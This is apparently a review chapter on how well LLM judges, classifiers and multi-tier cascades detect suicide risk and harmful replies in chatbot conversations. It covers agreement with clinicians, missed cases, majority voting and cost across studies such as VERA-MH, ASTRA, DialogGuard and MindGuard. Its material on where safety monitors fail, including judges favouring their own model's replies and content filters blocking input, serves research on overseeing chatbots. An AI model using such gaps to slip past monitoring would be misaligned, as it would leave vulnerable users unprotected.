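Suppose the user in the conversation about missed shifts has so far written only, "Not that it matters, they'd all be fine without me." Someone adds a sentence to step 2: "Count remarks that other people would be fine without the user."

| Step | Original prompt | With the added sentence |
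|---|---|---|
| 1. Words copied | "they'd all be fine without me" | "they'd all be fine without me" |
| 2. Wish to be dead or thoughts of suicide | No | Yes |
| 3. About the user's present state | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Flag | No | Yes |

Both columns use the same model and conversation. A clinician could defend either version, because the new sentence will catch some people who feel like a burden and some who are only sulking about work.

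Krishnan and colleagues used forum posts to test how prompt wording affects performance on a live judge's task. They kept the model fixed, changed the definition of suicide risk in its prompt, and concluded that a clinical definition closes the gap left by OpenAI's moderation scores. They contrast this with a study that kept the prompt fixed and compared 127 open models. In that study, newer and larger models did better, and extra training on mental health text brought no reliable gain. The two findings are compatible, because a very weak model can't apply even a well-written definition. A full description of a judge therefore includes its prompt as well as its model.

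Fixed answer fields show a reviewer which step led to the flag. The words a judge copies from the conversation can confirm what the user wrote, but they don't establish that those words produced the label. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) compared models that screened transcribed speech. Scores from different models correlated at up to 0.87, but when the models listed keywords as evidence, less than a quarter of the words on any two lists appeared on both.

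### VERA-MH: a judge and clinicians with the same form

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared VERA-MH's judge with clinicians at Spring Health, the mental health company that employs the researchers.

Language models played the users and followed ten profiles. Each profile set the user's suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and how openly the user would talk about it (low, moderate or high disclosure). Three models each played all ten profiles with each of three chatbots, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which produced 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

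Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it. The clinicians and the judge used the same 30-item form, which covers whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and kept to the proper limits of an AI. On each of these five dimensions, the chatbot's worst behaviour determined whether it was rated best practice, suboptimal or high potential for harm. A fourth option, "not relevant", was for conversations without risk.

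In the study by Bentley and colleagues, the three clinicians' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. GPT-4o's agreement with their majority rating was 0.81. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o was more reliable than a clinician, because a majority rating is steadier than one person's and a competent rater will usually agree with it better. When the study treated GPT-4o as a fourth rater, alpha was 0.76, so GPT-4o disagreed with the clinicians about as much as they disagreed with one another.

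A developer who chooses a judge by alpha alone can end up with one that misses more of the behaviour clinicians consider highly harmful. The clinicians' majority rating was high potential for harm in 106 cases. Of the four models that served as judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha, 0.82, but caught the fewest of these cases, 82 (77%). GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and caught 90 (85%). The alphas are too close to rank the judges with confidence.

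The conversations also included very few cases in which a chatbot missed risk entirely. Clinicians recorded this failure in only 4 of 270 ratings for noticing risk. They put 144 of 270 ratings for asking about risk in the harmful category because the chatbot never checked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Another 41 ratings recorded that the chatbot gave no specific crisis resource. There is therefore good evidence that VERA-MH's judge can grade what a chatbot does after it notices risk. It is much less certain that the judge would reliably catch a chatbot that ignores a disclosure and carries on with the requested task, such as shortening an email.

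### ASTRA: high accuracy and missed cases

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) tested ASTRA, a judge that labels the behaviour of both the user and the chatbot. Szoke designed ASTRA as an independent monitor for therapy chatbots, so it could eventually judge live conversations. But the test used 100 finished transcripts written by three clinicians, so ASTRA could read each conversation to the end.

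A version of GPT-5 answered eight yes-or-no questions about each transcript. Four covered the user's thoughts of self-harm, thoughts of harming others, flirting, and misuse of the tool. The other four covered the chatbot's poor responses to thoughts of self-harm, poor responses to thoughts of harming others, flirting, and rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks. Two people labelled every transcript using the judge's prompt, and a third decided the 6% of labels they disagreed on.

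Szoke used one prompt for the first 50 transcripts and a revised one, which also covered harm to minors, for the other 50. Accuracy was at least 0.90 in every category with both prompts. Sensitivity ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 with the first prompt and from 0.55 to 1.00 with the second. Because the prompts were used on different transcripts, the revision may not have caused the lower minimum sensitivity.

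The published rates imply these counts for three of the categories, with both prompts combined:

| What the judge looked for | Transcripts that contained it | Caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's thoughts of self-harm | 21 | 21 | 1.00 |
| Chatbot's poor response to such thoughts | 23 | 17 | 0.94 |
| Chatbot's rude or inappropriate remarks | 25 | 17 | 0.91 |

Accuracy counts every correct label, including the easy ones:

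accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

With the second prompt, 11 of 50 transcripts contained rude remarks. The judge flagged 6 of those 11 and none of the other 39, for an accuracy of 90%. A judge that never flagged anything would have reached 78%. If only one conversation in 100 contained a rude remark, ASTRA's accuracy at the same error rates would be 99.5%, but it would still miss nearly half of the conversations with rude remarks.

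For detecting self-harm risk, the middle row of the table matters more than the results on rude remarks. ASTRA recognised all 21 users with thoughts of self-harm, though this result is compatible with a true sensitivity of 84%. It missed 6 of the 23 transcripts in which the chatbot handled such thoughts badly. Poor replies may be harder to detect because the problem is often something they leave out.

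The human labels are odd too, because raters marked more transcripts as containing a poor response to thoughts of self-harm than as containing the thoughts themselves. The chatbot may have raised the subject unprompted in some transcripts, or the raters may have applied the two definitions differently.

Szoke also had to replace Microsoft Azure's default content filter so that the model could process descriptions of suicide and self-harm. If a similar filter blocks a live judge's input, some of the most worrying messages will get no label. An operator needs a rule for handling missing labels that doesn't treat those messages as safe.

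### Votes, second judges and debates

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a judge can label the same conversation differently on different runs. Operators can reduce this variation by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness and is unrelated to the temperature used to correct a classifier's scores. They can also run the judge several times and take the majority answer. Szoke ran ASTRA once per transcript but recommends this approach for future work.

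Majority voting across repeated runs of an LLM judge works well against random errors. If each run has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of five runs is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the judge is wrong on the same 20% of conversations in every run, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

A majority vote can also suppress a weak signal. If a live judge flags the remark about being fine without the user in 30% of runs, a majority of five runs would flag it about 16% of the time. Requiring only one flag in five runs would raise that to 83%, but would also produce more false flags.

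In practice, a judge's scores may vary little between runs. When Bentley and colleagues ran each VERA-MH judge five times, its agreement with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98. Smaller models can be less consistent. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* recommends averaging three runs, and found that Llama 3.1 8B became far less consistent when it read automatic transcripts of speech. Two other small models stayed consistent, but their scores correlated only modestly (0.38 to 0.56) with the outcome they were meant to predict, so a consistent judge can still be inaccurate.

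#### Four arrangements in DialogGuard

*DialogGuard* (Luo, 2025) compared four ways of organising an LLM judge: a single judge; two judges, the second of which saw the first's score and reasoning before giving its own; a debate in which two models argued for and against the presence of risk and a third scored the exchange; and a majority vote over 10, 20 or 40 runs of one judge.

The judges had to detect harm in chatbots' replies, such as insults, manipulation and psychological harm, rather than suicide risk in users. The reference labels came from a general safety dataset, not clinicians. Each type of harm had 200 harmful and 200 safe replies. The results below are for psychological harm, averaged over three models. The false positive rates follow from the published accuracy and sensitivity.

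| Arrangement | Harmful replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 99.7% | 52% |
| Second judge | 98.7% | 47% |
| Debate | 99.3% | 80% |
| Vote over 10 runs | 99.7% | 50% |
| Vote over 40 runs | 99.7% | 50% |

The single judge already caught almost every harmful reply, so the useful improvement would have been fewer false flags. Using forty votes made almost no difference, as one would expect if the judge misclassifies the same safe replies on every run. The debate made the results much worse, perhaps because a model told to argue that a reply is risky can nearly always find an argument.

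The second judge helped a little here and more with insults, where average accuracy rose from 77% to 84%. Luo reasonably prefers a second judge to a debate. But an older, much smaller classifier with no training on the task reached 80.5% on insults, better than any of the three models as a single judge. All of these arrangements still require checking whether the criteria draw the line in the right place.

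#### A jury of different models

Votes from different models are more likely to correct one another's errors, but the weaker models' votes also count. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) also tested evaluation judges in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. Three models graded replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Each model answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies, with one question per call.

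Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed best with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (like alpha, kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement). A Qwen model scored 0.68 and Kimi K2 scored 0.56. A jury that took the majority vote of all three scored 0.74, just below Gemini alone, so a jury is a sensible precaution for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. Some developers save money by sending only uncertain cases to another judge.

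Agreement with the human labels depended more on the question than on whether the judges voted as a jury. The jury's kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or expanded on the user's delusion. Reese and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to how abstract the second question is. Clinicians helped write the criteria, but the two people who supplied the reference labels had no clinical training, so the study can't establish that the judges would agree with clinicians.

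### When clinicians disagree

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies in serious mental health situations. It reports that the experts agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This disagreement affects any comparison of an LLM judge with such experts.

A simple model shows the effect. Assume that every reply has a correct label and that each clinician independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

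agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, implies that e is about 15%. A perfect judge would then match a single clinician only 85% of the time, and a judge that is wrong on 10% of replies would match 78% of the time. The measured gap between the two judges would be seven percentage points instead of the true ten. Against the majority of three clinicians, the perfect judge would score about 94%, so extra raters make a comparison more informative as well as less variable.

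Raw agreement also depends on how common each label is. If 80% of replies were desirable and two clinicians assigned labels at random in that proportion, they would agree 68% of the time, so agreement of 74% would be only slightly better than chance. If half the replies were desirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and 74% would be well above chance.

OpenAI's automated evaluation scored an updated GPT-5 at 91% compliance with the company's desired behaviour in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The announcement doesn't report how often these automated scores match the clinicians' ratings. A consistent bias in the grader would affect both versions' scores, so the improvement is more credible than the 91% figure.

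#### Differences of principle

The model above treats disagreement as random error around a correct answer. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement that is harder to fix. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute training session, but only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the replies. Replies that risked supporting suicidal ideation were among those they disagreed about most.

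Much of this disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a score of 2 for how clear the chatbot was about its limits. That psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that the more lenient psychiatrist scored 4, the stricter one scored 163 a 2. The average for those replies is 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view, and adding raters would only change the mix of views in the average.

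Reliability may be low partly because most of the replies are similar in quality, so the ratings mainly reflect small differences in raters' taste. But that can't explain why two psychiatrists consistently applied opposite standards.

The clinicians in the VERA-MH study agreed with each other much more, probably because their form settled such questions in advance. On that form, for example, a chatbot's failure to disclose or mention that it is an AI counts as suboptimal. The clinicians also trained together, worked for the same company and received feedback between batches. Their alpha of 0.77 is good evidence that clinicians can apply Spring Health's policy consistently, but not that clinicians elsewhere would have chosen that policy.

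Even with the form, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because one item can decide the whole rating. For a live judge, the equivalent policy question might be whether a passing wish to be dead should trigger a banner. An operator should settle this in the criteria before measuring agreement. Otherwise, low agreement could mean either that the judge is poor or that the raters were applying different policies.

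### Shared errors, plain-spoken users and model updates

A judge may make the same mistakes as a chatbot built on the same model. Reese and colleagues avoided this by choosing judges from model families that hadn't written any of the replies. Bentley and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the judge and one of the chatbots. The judge's agreement with clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 on those with Gemini 3.

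That may be a judge favouring its own work, but GPT-4o's replies may also have been easier to grade, since the clinicians agreed with one another most on its conversations and the other three judges' results on them were statistically similar. With 30 conversations per chatbot, the study can't separate the two explanations, and Bentley and colleagues recommend pooling several judges.

Simulated users are another problem, because real people often hint at suicidal thoughts or hide them. In VERA-MH, only 65 of 178 clinician ratings of how openly a simulated user disclosed risk matched the user's profile. Users seemed more open than their profiles about as often as they seemed less open. But only 27% of the disclosure ratings were "low", and the judge agreed with clinicians more when users were open and at imminent risk, so agreement would probably be lower in a test with more guarded users.

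The clinicians also found the simulated users' communication only somewhat realistic, with a median of 3 out of 5, and noticed that the users repeated themselves. The researchers have since given them a memory of their earlier statements. None of the simulated users in VERA-MH was under 18. Human writers produced ASTRA's transcripts and were told to make half of the risk behaviours subtle. One of the study's examples of a subtle behaviour is a user thinking about not waking up. On the Columbia scale, that is a direct statement of passive ideation, and it is much easier to recognise than a remark that others would be fine without the user.

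A judge's measured agreement with clinicians may not hold after its model is updated. GPT-4o's ratings agreed at 0.98 across five runs and GPT-5.2's at 0.93, but agreement between the two models was only 0.78. Replacing one with the other would therefore change many more ratings than rerunning either. The newer model's ratings weren't clearly closer to the clinicians' overall, though it was the best at detecting harmful behaviour. An operator can avoid this problem by using a dated snapshot of the model, as Szoke did, but only until the provider withdraws it.

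An LLM judge that clinicians checked on an older chatbot's short answers may do worse on a newer chatbot's long answers, because these may be harder to grade. Jafari and colleagues found that their psychiatrists disagreed more about how GPT-5 handled its limits than about how any of the other three chatbots handled theirs.

The obvious safeguard is to keep a set of conversations that clinicians have labelled, run every new judge on it, and add examples from every new chatbot. Doing this well takes a lot of clinician time. VERA-MH needed 270 clinician readings for its 90 conversations, and even its 106 harmful ratings were too few to rank the judges with confidence. A set with 20 harmful cases would be enough to reveal a judge that had stopped working, but not to reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 77%, which would add fewer than two misses.

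## Experiments that add, remove or reorder tiers

Measuring how much a detector adds to a system with other detectors requires more than its own accuracy. An operator can run every tier on the same labelled conversations, including those the tier wouldn't receive in normal use, and record each verdict. The verdicts show each tier's own sensitivity, which risky conversations only it catches, which false alarms only it raises, and how the whole system's results change without it.

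### Measuring a tier's contribution

Suppose 100 conversations show risk. The rules catch 40 of them and the classifier catches 85, with 38 in common.

| | Classifier catches | Classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules catch | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Rules miss | 47 | 13 | 60 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

If either tier can raise a flag, the system catches 87. Removing the rules would lose two of those catches, while removing the classifier would lose 47. The rules' sensitivity of 40% does not show how little they add. If the tiers' errors had been independent, both tiers would have caught only 34 of the same cases, and the total would have been 91.

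The same test should include harmless conversations. Suppose the classifier flags 300 out of 10,000 and the rules flag 50, including 20 that the classifier also flags. The rules then add 30 false alarms and two catches. If 0.05% of conversations showed risk, adding the rules would produce 10 extra catches and about 3,000 extra false alarms per million conversations, or 300 false alarms for each catch. That could be acceptable if a flag only displays a banner, but not if it sends a message to a relative. Someone should also read the two conversations that only the rules caught, because retraining the classifier on similar examples might make the rules unnecessary.

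The credit each tier gets depends on the order in which the operator adds them. If the rules come first, they get credit for 40 catches and the classifier adds 47. If the classifier comes first, it gets credit for 85 and the rules add two. The Shapley value, which averages over both orders, gives the rules 21 and the classifier 66. For an operator who already has the classifier and is deciding whether to keep the rules, the relevant figure is the two catches the rules add.

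Removing one tier at a time can also mislead. If two tiers catch exactly the same conversations, removing either one loses no detections, but removing both loses everything they catch. An operator who wants to drop several tiers has to test removing them together.

Lyu and colleagues' results show the effect of order in real data. Their revised system produced 50 more blocks, and they attributed a net six of these to the new rules. That figure assumes that the reworded instructions for extracting facts were already in place. When the same rules are applied to facts extracted with the old instructions, they change only one of the 500 outcomes. The team had saved the extracted facts, so it could calculate both figures without running the language model again.

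#### Testing a paired difference

McNemar's test compares two arrangements of tiers run on the same conversations. It uses only the conversations that one arrangement gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest can't show which arrangement is better. It then calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both arrangements were equally likely to be the correct one.

Suppose a new classifier catches 89 of the 100 risky conversations and the old one caught 85. If the new one caught 10 that the old one missed and missed 6 that the old one caught, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.45, so chance could easily explain the difference. If it gained four and lost none, the p-value is 0.125. With no losses, it would need six gains to get below the usual limit of 0.05. Lyu and colleagues reported an increase of 10 percentage points in blocked replies, with a 95% interval of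 6.9 to 13.4 and a p-value below 0.00000001.

The test is less useful for rules added to an any-tier system, because adding them can never lose a catch. A confidence interval for their unique catches is more informative. Two in 100 is compatible with a true share from about 0.5% to 7%, so this test set is too small to show whether the rules are nearly useless or fairly valuable.

Messages from the same conversation, or repeated runs of one scenario, aren't independent observations. Analysts can account for this with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole conversations at random, keeps each one's results under both arrangements together, and recalculates the difference between the arrangements each time.

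An operator can use recorded verdicts to test adding, removing or reordering tiers only if the tiers don't alter the conversation. If a flag changes the chatbot's reply, the user may write something different next, so the operator has to run the conversation again with and without the tier.

### Adding a text match to a judge

Lyu and colleagues compared their rule-based system with an LLM judge on the same 294 conversations, using the same Llama model for both. The comparison also serves as a small test of a pattern rule. In 55 instances, the judge required a crisis resource that the reply already contained, and an exact text match would have prevented all of these errors.

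The pattern match itself may explain little of the improvement, though. When the researchers gave the same model a list of factual questions, including whether the reply contained a recognised resource, it answered yes to that question for 54 of the 55. Asking a narrow question would have fixed nearly all the errors without a pattern rule. The rule is still worth having because it costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it matches only the two American numbers, so it would miss a correct British helpline number.

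Correcting the judge's most obvious mistake also did little to increase its agreement with the rule-based system. The two systems reached the same final outcome in 35.4% of conversations. Agreement rose to 39.1% when the researchers converted the judge's answers into outcomes in the same way as the rule-based system's, and to at most 41.5% when they also cancelled the judge's mistaken requirements for a resource. These figures don't measure accuracy, but the small increase shows that most of the disagreements had other causes.

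### Cascades that pass on uncertain cases

A cascade needs a rule for deciding which cases go to the next tier. The rule determines how much the cascade costs to run and which mistakes a later tier can correct.

#### Two-stage voting

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, from October 2025, tests a cascade that starts with a BERT classifier. The cascade keeps BERT's label if the post is short and the score is clearly high or clearly low, and sends all other posts to a second stage. On a Reddit test set of 23,200 posts, half from r/SuicideWatch and half from r/teenagers, it sent 7,519 (32%) to the second stage.

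The researchers tried two versions of the second stage. In one, an LLM labels the post under three prompts (one quick to suspect risk, one sceptical and one balanced), and BERT breaks ties. In the other, an LLM fills in six fields, such as whether the post expresses intent or uses a metaphor, and several small conventional models combine these with BERT's score. The published sensitivities and F1 scores imply roughly these counts:

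| System | Risky posts caught (of 11,603) | Harmless posts flagged (of 11,597) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 11,221 | 215 |
| BERT, then small models using LLM fields | 11,380 | 244 |
| BERT, then LLM vote | 11,453 | 421 |

On a test set where half the posts were risky, the LLM vote found 232 more risky posts and added 206 false alarms, less than one for each extra catch. If only 0.05% of posts were risky, the same error rates would add about 1,800 false alarms for each extra catch, compared with about 370 for the version with small models. On the posts that BERT passed to the next tier, the LLM vote lowered the F1 score from 97.2% to 96.6%, while the small models raised it to 97.4%.

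The more impressive result comes from 1,605 posts, written by a language model, that only hint at suicidal thoughts. This dataset has no harmless posts, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%. BERT alone caught 88.5% of the posts, and the two cascades caught 99.4% and 99.9%. With the prompt that makes it quick to flag risk, GPT-5 caught 99%, but it also flagged about 82% of the harmless Reddit posts.

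All 1,605 posts reached the second stage, perhaps because they were long. They averaged 420 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 168 for the Reddit posts. A short chat message such as "they'd all be fine without me" would reach the LLM only if BERT classified it with low confidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the rule for passing posts on can detect hints.

Sending only 32% of posts to the LLM also saves few calls, because each of those posts needs three. That averages 0.97 calls per post, almost as many as running a single prompt on every post. The version with small models makes about 0.32 calls per post and raises far fewer false alarms, so it looks like the better choice.

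#### The adaptive multi-agent screen

*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, April 2026) describes a cascade in which every tier is the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a different prompt. The prompts give the model the roles of frontline worker, risk specialist and legal reviewer. Each tier labels the text "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate", and a person reviews any text that all three escalate.

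Each tier calls the model repeatedly and estimates how often it gives each label. It rules out a label once even an optimistic estimate for it is lower than a pessimistic estimate for the leading label. If only one label remains, the tier uses it. If the tier has used up its budget of calls and more than one label remains, it passes the text on. The number of calls depends on how consistent the model is:

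calls per label = 2 × ln(2 / error chance) / gap²

The gap is the difference between the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels. With a 5% chance of error and a gap of 0.5, the formula gives about 90 calls, or 30 for each of the three labels. With a gap of 0.2, it gives about 550. Budgets of 10 and 50 calls were too small for the system to decide any case, so it sent them all to human review.

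With a budget of 100 calls per tier, the system sent 3.7% of 161 chatbot replies and 0.8% of 250 Reddit posts to a person. On the replies, accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 75.2% for a single call to the model, and the false positive rate fell from 15.9% to 9.5%. Karnam and Joshi describe this as a 40% reduction. The rates imply a drop from 7 of 44 safe replies to 4 of 42. Using each of the three prompts once already reduced the count to 5 of 44. The 95% interval for the 9.5% rate is 3.7% to 22.1%, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. On the Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 79.8%.

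The adaptive system used 77 to 89 calls per text but missed 32 of 113 unsafe replies, the same number as a single call. Repeating the question identifies the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. Karnam and Joshi attribute the misses mainly to bad labels, and some of the "unsafe" replies were indeed appropriate refusals. Every working version also missed the same five of 50 posts from Reddit's r/SuicideWatch. Two of the five denied suicidal intent, one came from a caregiver, and two expressed distress indirectly. A later tier could have helped with the two indirect posts, but the first tier's confidence was high enough that it didn't pass them on.

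The share passed to people also depends heavily on what counts as uncertain. Sending a prompt to human review whenever a fact needed for the decision was undetermined would have meant reviewing 431 of Lyu and colleagues' 500 borderline prompts. Treating undetermined facts as harmless would have reduced blocked replies from 80 to 24, but the study has no evidence on how many crises that would miss.

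#### When a cascade or a panel doesn't pay

Dividing the earlier cost formula by the cost of a judge call gives a cascade's cost relative to running the judge on everything:

relative cost = classifier's cost / judge's cost + share passed on

A cascade saves money only if the share of decisions it passes on, plus the first tier's cost per decision as a fraction of the larger model's, is below 1. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), which covers general decision tasks rather than self-harm, reports one cascade that saved money and one that didn't. The first passed on 30% of decisions and matched the larger model's accuracy at 37% of its cost. The second passed on 56%, cost 8% more than the larger model alone and was no more accurate. Its first tier must have cost about half as much per decision as the larger model.

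Adding more models can also lower accuracy. Krishnan and colleagues combined three LLM judges, OpenAI's moderation scores and a model that rated eight aspects of risk. The best single judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an average F1 of 0.562 across the four severity levels. A majority vote of the three judges scored 0.542, and the full system with a final adjudicating model scored 0.503. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that voting discards the best judge's correct answers when the other judges are wrong. The differences are small for a sample of 516 posts, but an operator has no reason to pay for the larger system based on these results.

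### Adding a classifier to a chatbot

Farinhas and colleagues tested whether MindGuard improves a chatbot's behaviour, which its accuracy on single messages can't establish. They wrote 145 scenarios in which a language model played a patient who began with ordinary subjects, such as stress at work, and brought up a crisis at a set point. Of these, 67 concerned self-harm and 78 harm to others. The team ran each scenario five times, for 725 conversations, both with and without a classifier. When the classifier flagged a message, the chatbot received an instruction to respond to the safety risk.

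A judge then graded each conversation for two failures. In a missed crisis, the chatbot continued ordinary therapy without taking an immediate safety step, such as offering crisis resources. In harmful engagement, it responded in ways that could normalise, encourage or facilitate dangerous behaviour, whether or not it had noticed the crisis. These results are for GLM-4.6 as the chatbot, and the last row is calculated from the published percentage reductions.

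| System | Missed crises | Harmful engagement |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 alone | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| With MindGuard 4B | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| With gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | about 14% | about 7% |

The drop from 25.1% to 7.6% is too large to be chance. Even if all five runs of each scenario had the same outcome, leaving only 145 independent observations, the 95% interval for the improvement would be about 9 to 26 percentage points. MindGuard's lead over gpt-oss-safeguard is less certain because, under the same assumption, the interval for that difference just includes zero, though a paired analysis might narrow it. Farinhas and colleagues found similar trends with two versions of a Qwen model as the chatbot.

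GLM-4.6 handled about three-quarters of the crises without help, so MindGuard's correct flags probably mattered mostly in the remaining quarter. If a classifier caught 90% of those and every flag led to a safe reply, 2.5% of conversations would still have a missed crisis, but the actual figure was three times as high. MindGuard may have missed some of the same hints as GLM-4.6, or GLM-4.6 may have received the instruction and not followed it. An operator would want to count these two failures separately, because better detection would fix only the first.

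A more serious concern is that GLM-4.6 filled four roles in the experiment. It was the chatbot, simulated the patients in MindGuard's training conversations, labelled the training data and graded the final results. MindGuard was therefore trained on data labelled by the same model that graded which crises were missed, which could favour MindGuard over gpt-oss-safeguard. The results with Qwen vary only the chatbot, so the grader could still have favoured MindGuard. Having clinicians grade even a sample of the conversations would help to settle this.

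The test also consists entirely of crises, so it can't measure how often the classifier would interrupt a conversation about a bad week at work. Its headline rates combine self-harm with threats to others. Farinhas and colleagues fairly call it an illustrative demonstration. It is good evidence that a flag tied to an instruction can change a chatbot's replies, but weak evidence about how much MindGuard would reduce missed suicide risk among real users.

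### Telling the chatbot about the risk

A flag can give the chatbot information, instructions or both. In October 2026, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues tested these options in *Risk and Refusal*. They gave eight language models posts about suicide or self-harm from three datasets. Each model answered with no extra help, with a label describing the risk in the post, with a response protocol developed by clinicians, or with both.

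The protocol has three levels. At the crisis level, it requires the model to express concern, validate the person's distress, give emergency and crisis line numbers, encourage contact with a trusted person, and ask whether the user is safe. The model chooses the level when it has only the protocol, but when it has both the protocol and a label, the label sets the level.

GPT-5-nano graded the replies against 29 possible faults, including ignoring the disclosure, giving inaccurate information and agreeing uncritically. A reply with at least one fault counted as risky. Replies counted as refusals if they refused explicitly or if they only referred the person elsewhere or offered generic text. The table shows percentages of the replies to the r/SuicideWatch posts.

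| Model and outcome | No help | Label only | Protocol only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, risky | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risky | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals | 12.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Phi-4-mini, risky | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, refusals | 21.5 | 18.6 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, risky | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

On these posts, the label made replies significantly riskier for four of the eight models and significantly safer for none. Goel and colleagues used paired McNemar tests with a correction for multiple comparisons, so these increases in risk are unlikely to be due to chance. The label also made Llama much less likely to refuse, which a system that measured only refusals would have recorded as an improvement.

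The label's effect was more mixed on the other two datasets. It lowered the share of risky replies for some models, including gpt-oss-20b, but raised it from 24.3% to 67.4% for Gemma-3-27B on posts from X. Gemma's replies addressed the disclosures more but contained far more inaccurate information, such as unsuitable support resources or advice to seek a higher level of help than needed.

Part of the increase may come from how the experiment measured risk, since a reply that engages with someone's situation has more chances to contain one of 29 faults than a short refusal does. The label prompt also differed from the basic prompt in more than the label, because it instructed the models to be attentive and supportive and not to mention the labels. Still, telling a chatbot that a user may be suicidal is not enough to make its reply safe.

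The protocol alone significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and adding the label made the reduction significant in all 24. Most of the reduction therefore came without the label. Once the protocol was in place, the label still cut Phi-4-mini's refusals on the r/SuicideWatch posts from 10.7% to 0.7%. The label's effect depends on what the system already has, as the rules' effect did in the invented case. The label made Phi-4-mini's replies riskier when used without the protocol, but slightly reduced the share of risky replies when added to it.

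The size of the protocol's benefit is less certain. Several of the same researchers developed the fault list, so the protocol may partly lead models to write what the grader scores highly. Clinicians reviewed the findings, but a language model graded the thousands of replies.

These results suggest that the MindGuard test needed another comparison. When MindGuard raised a flag, the chatbot received an instruction, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of detecting the crisis from the benefit of the instruction. A third version of the chatbot, with the instruction in every conversation and no classifier, would separate the two. If it performed as well as the version with MindGuard, the classifier would be useful mainly for keeping crisis advice out of conversations that don't need it. Testing that benefit would require harmless conversations, which neither experiment focused on.

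### Measured prices and delays

Krishnan and colleagues published prices for suicide-risk judges in September 2026. They used hosted models, whose providers choose the hardware, and most of the judges returned only one letter.

| System | Price per 1,000 posts | Delay per post |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, one call | $1.05 | 0.56 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning before the label | about three times as much | not in the published summary |
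| Claude Fable 5, one call | $7.13 | not in the published summary |
| Several models plus an adjudicator | four times the tokens | about 5 seconds |

Haiku, the cheapest option in the table, was also the most accurate at rating severity, with an average F1 of 0.562 compared with 0.520 for Fable 5. Asking Haiku to reason first reduced its score to 0.435. On a second set of short statements written by clinicians, however, reasoning raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 76.5%. An operator should test reasoning on real chat messages before deciding whether to use it.

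At these prices, Haiku would cost $1,050 to judge a million messages, or about $33 to judge only the 31,435 that the classifier flagged in the earlier example. Fable 5 would cost $7,130 and about $224. Chat messages are usually shorter than Reddit posts, but a judge that needs context has to reread the conversation for each new message. For 17 messages of equal length, it would read nine times as much text (153 message-lengths instead of 17), not counting the chatbot's replies. Providers may charge less for recently processed text, so the cost increase could be smaller.

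Delays for guard models are hard to compare with these. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* timed guard models on 450 general safety prompts, using servers with NVIDIA's B200-class graphics processors. It sent one request at a time and measured the delay on the server itself. The times therefore exclude network travel and queues, and are close to the best a busy operator could expect with that hardware. The exception was OpenAI's moderation model, which Artificial Analysis could test only through OpenAI's hosted service, so comparisons with the other models also reflect differences in hosting. NVIDIA was a partner in the project and makes some of the guard models tested, though Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent.

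How much of the delay users notice also depends on whether the check covers the user's message or the chatbot's answer. A guard model can read the user's message while the chatbot is generating its answer, but a check on the answer may have to hold back text until the check is done.

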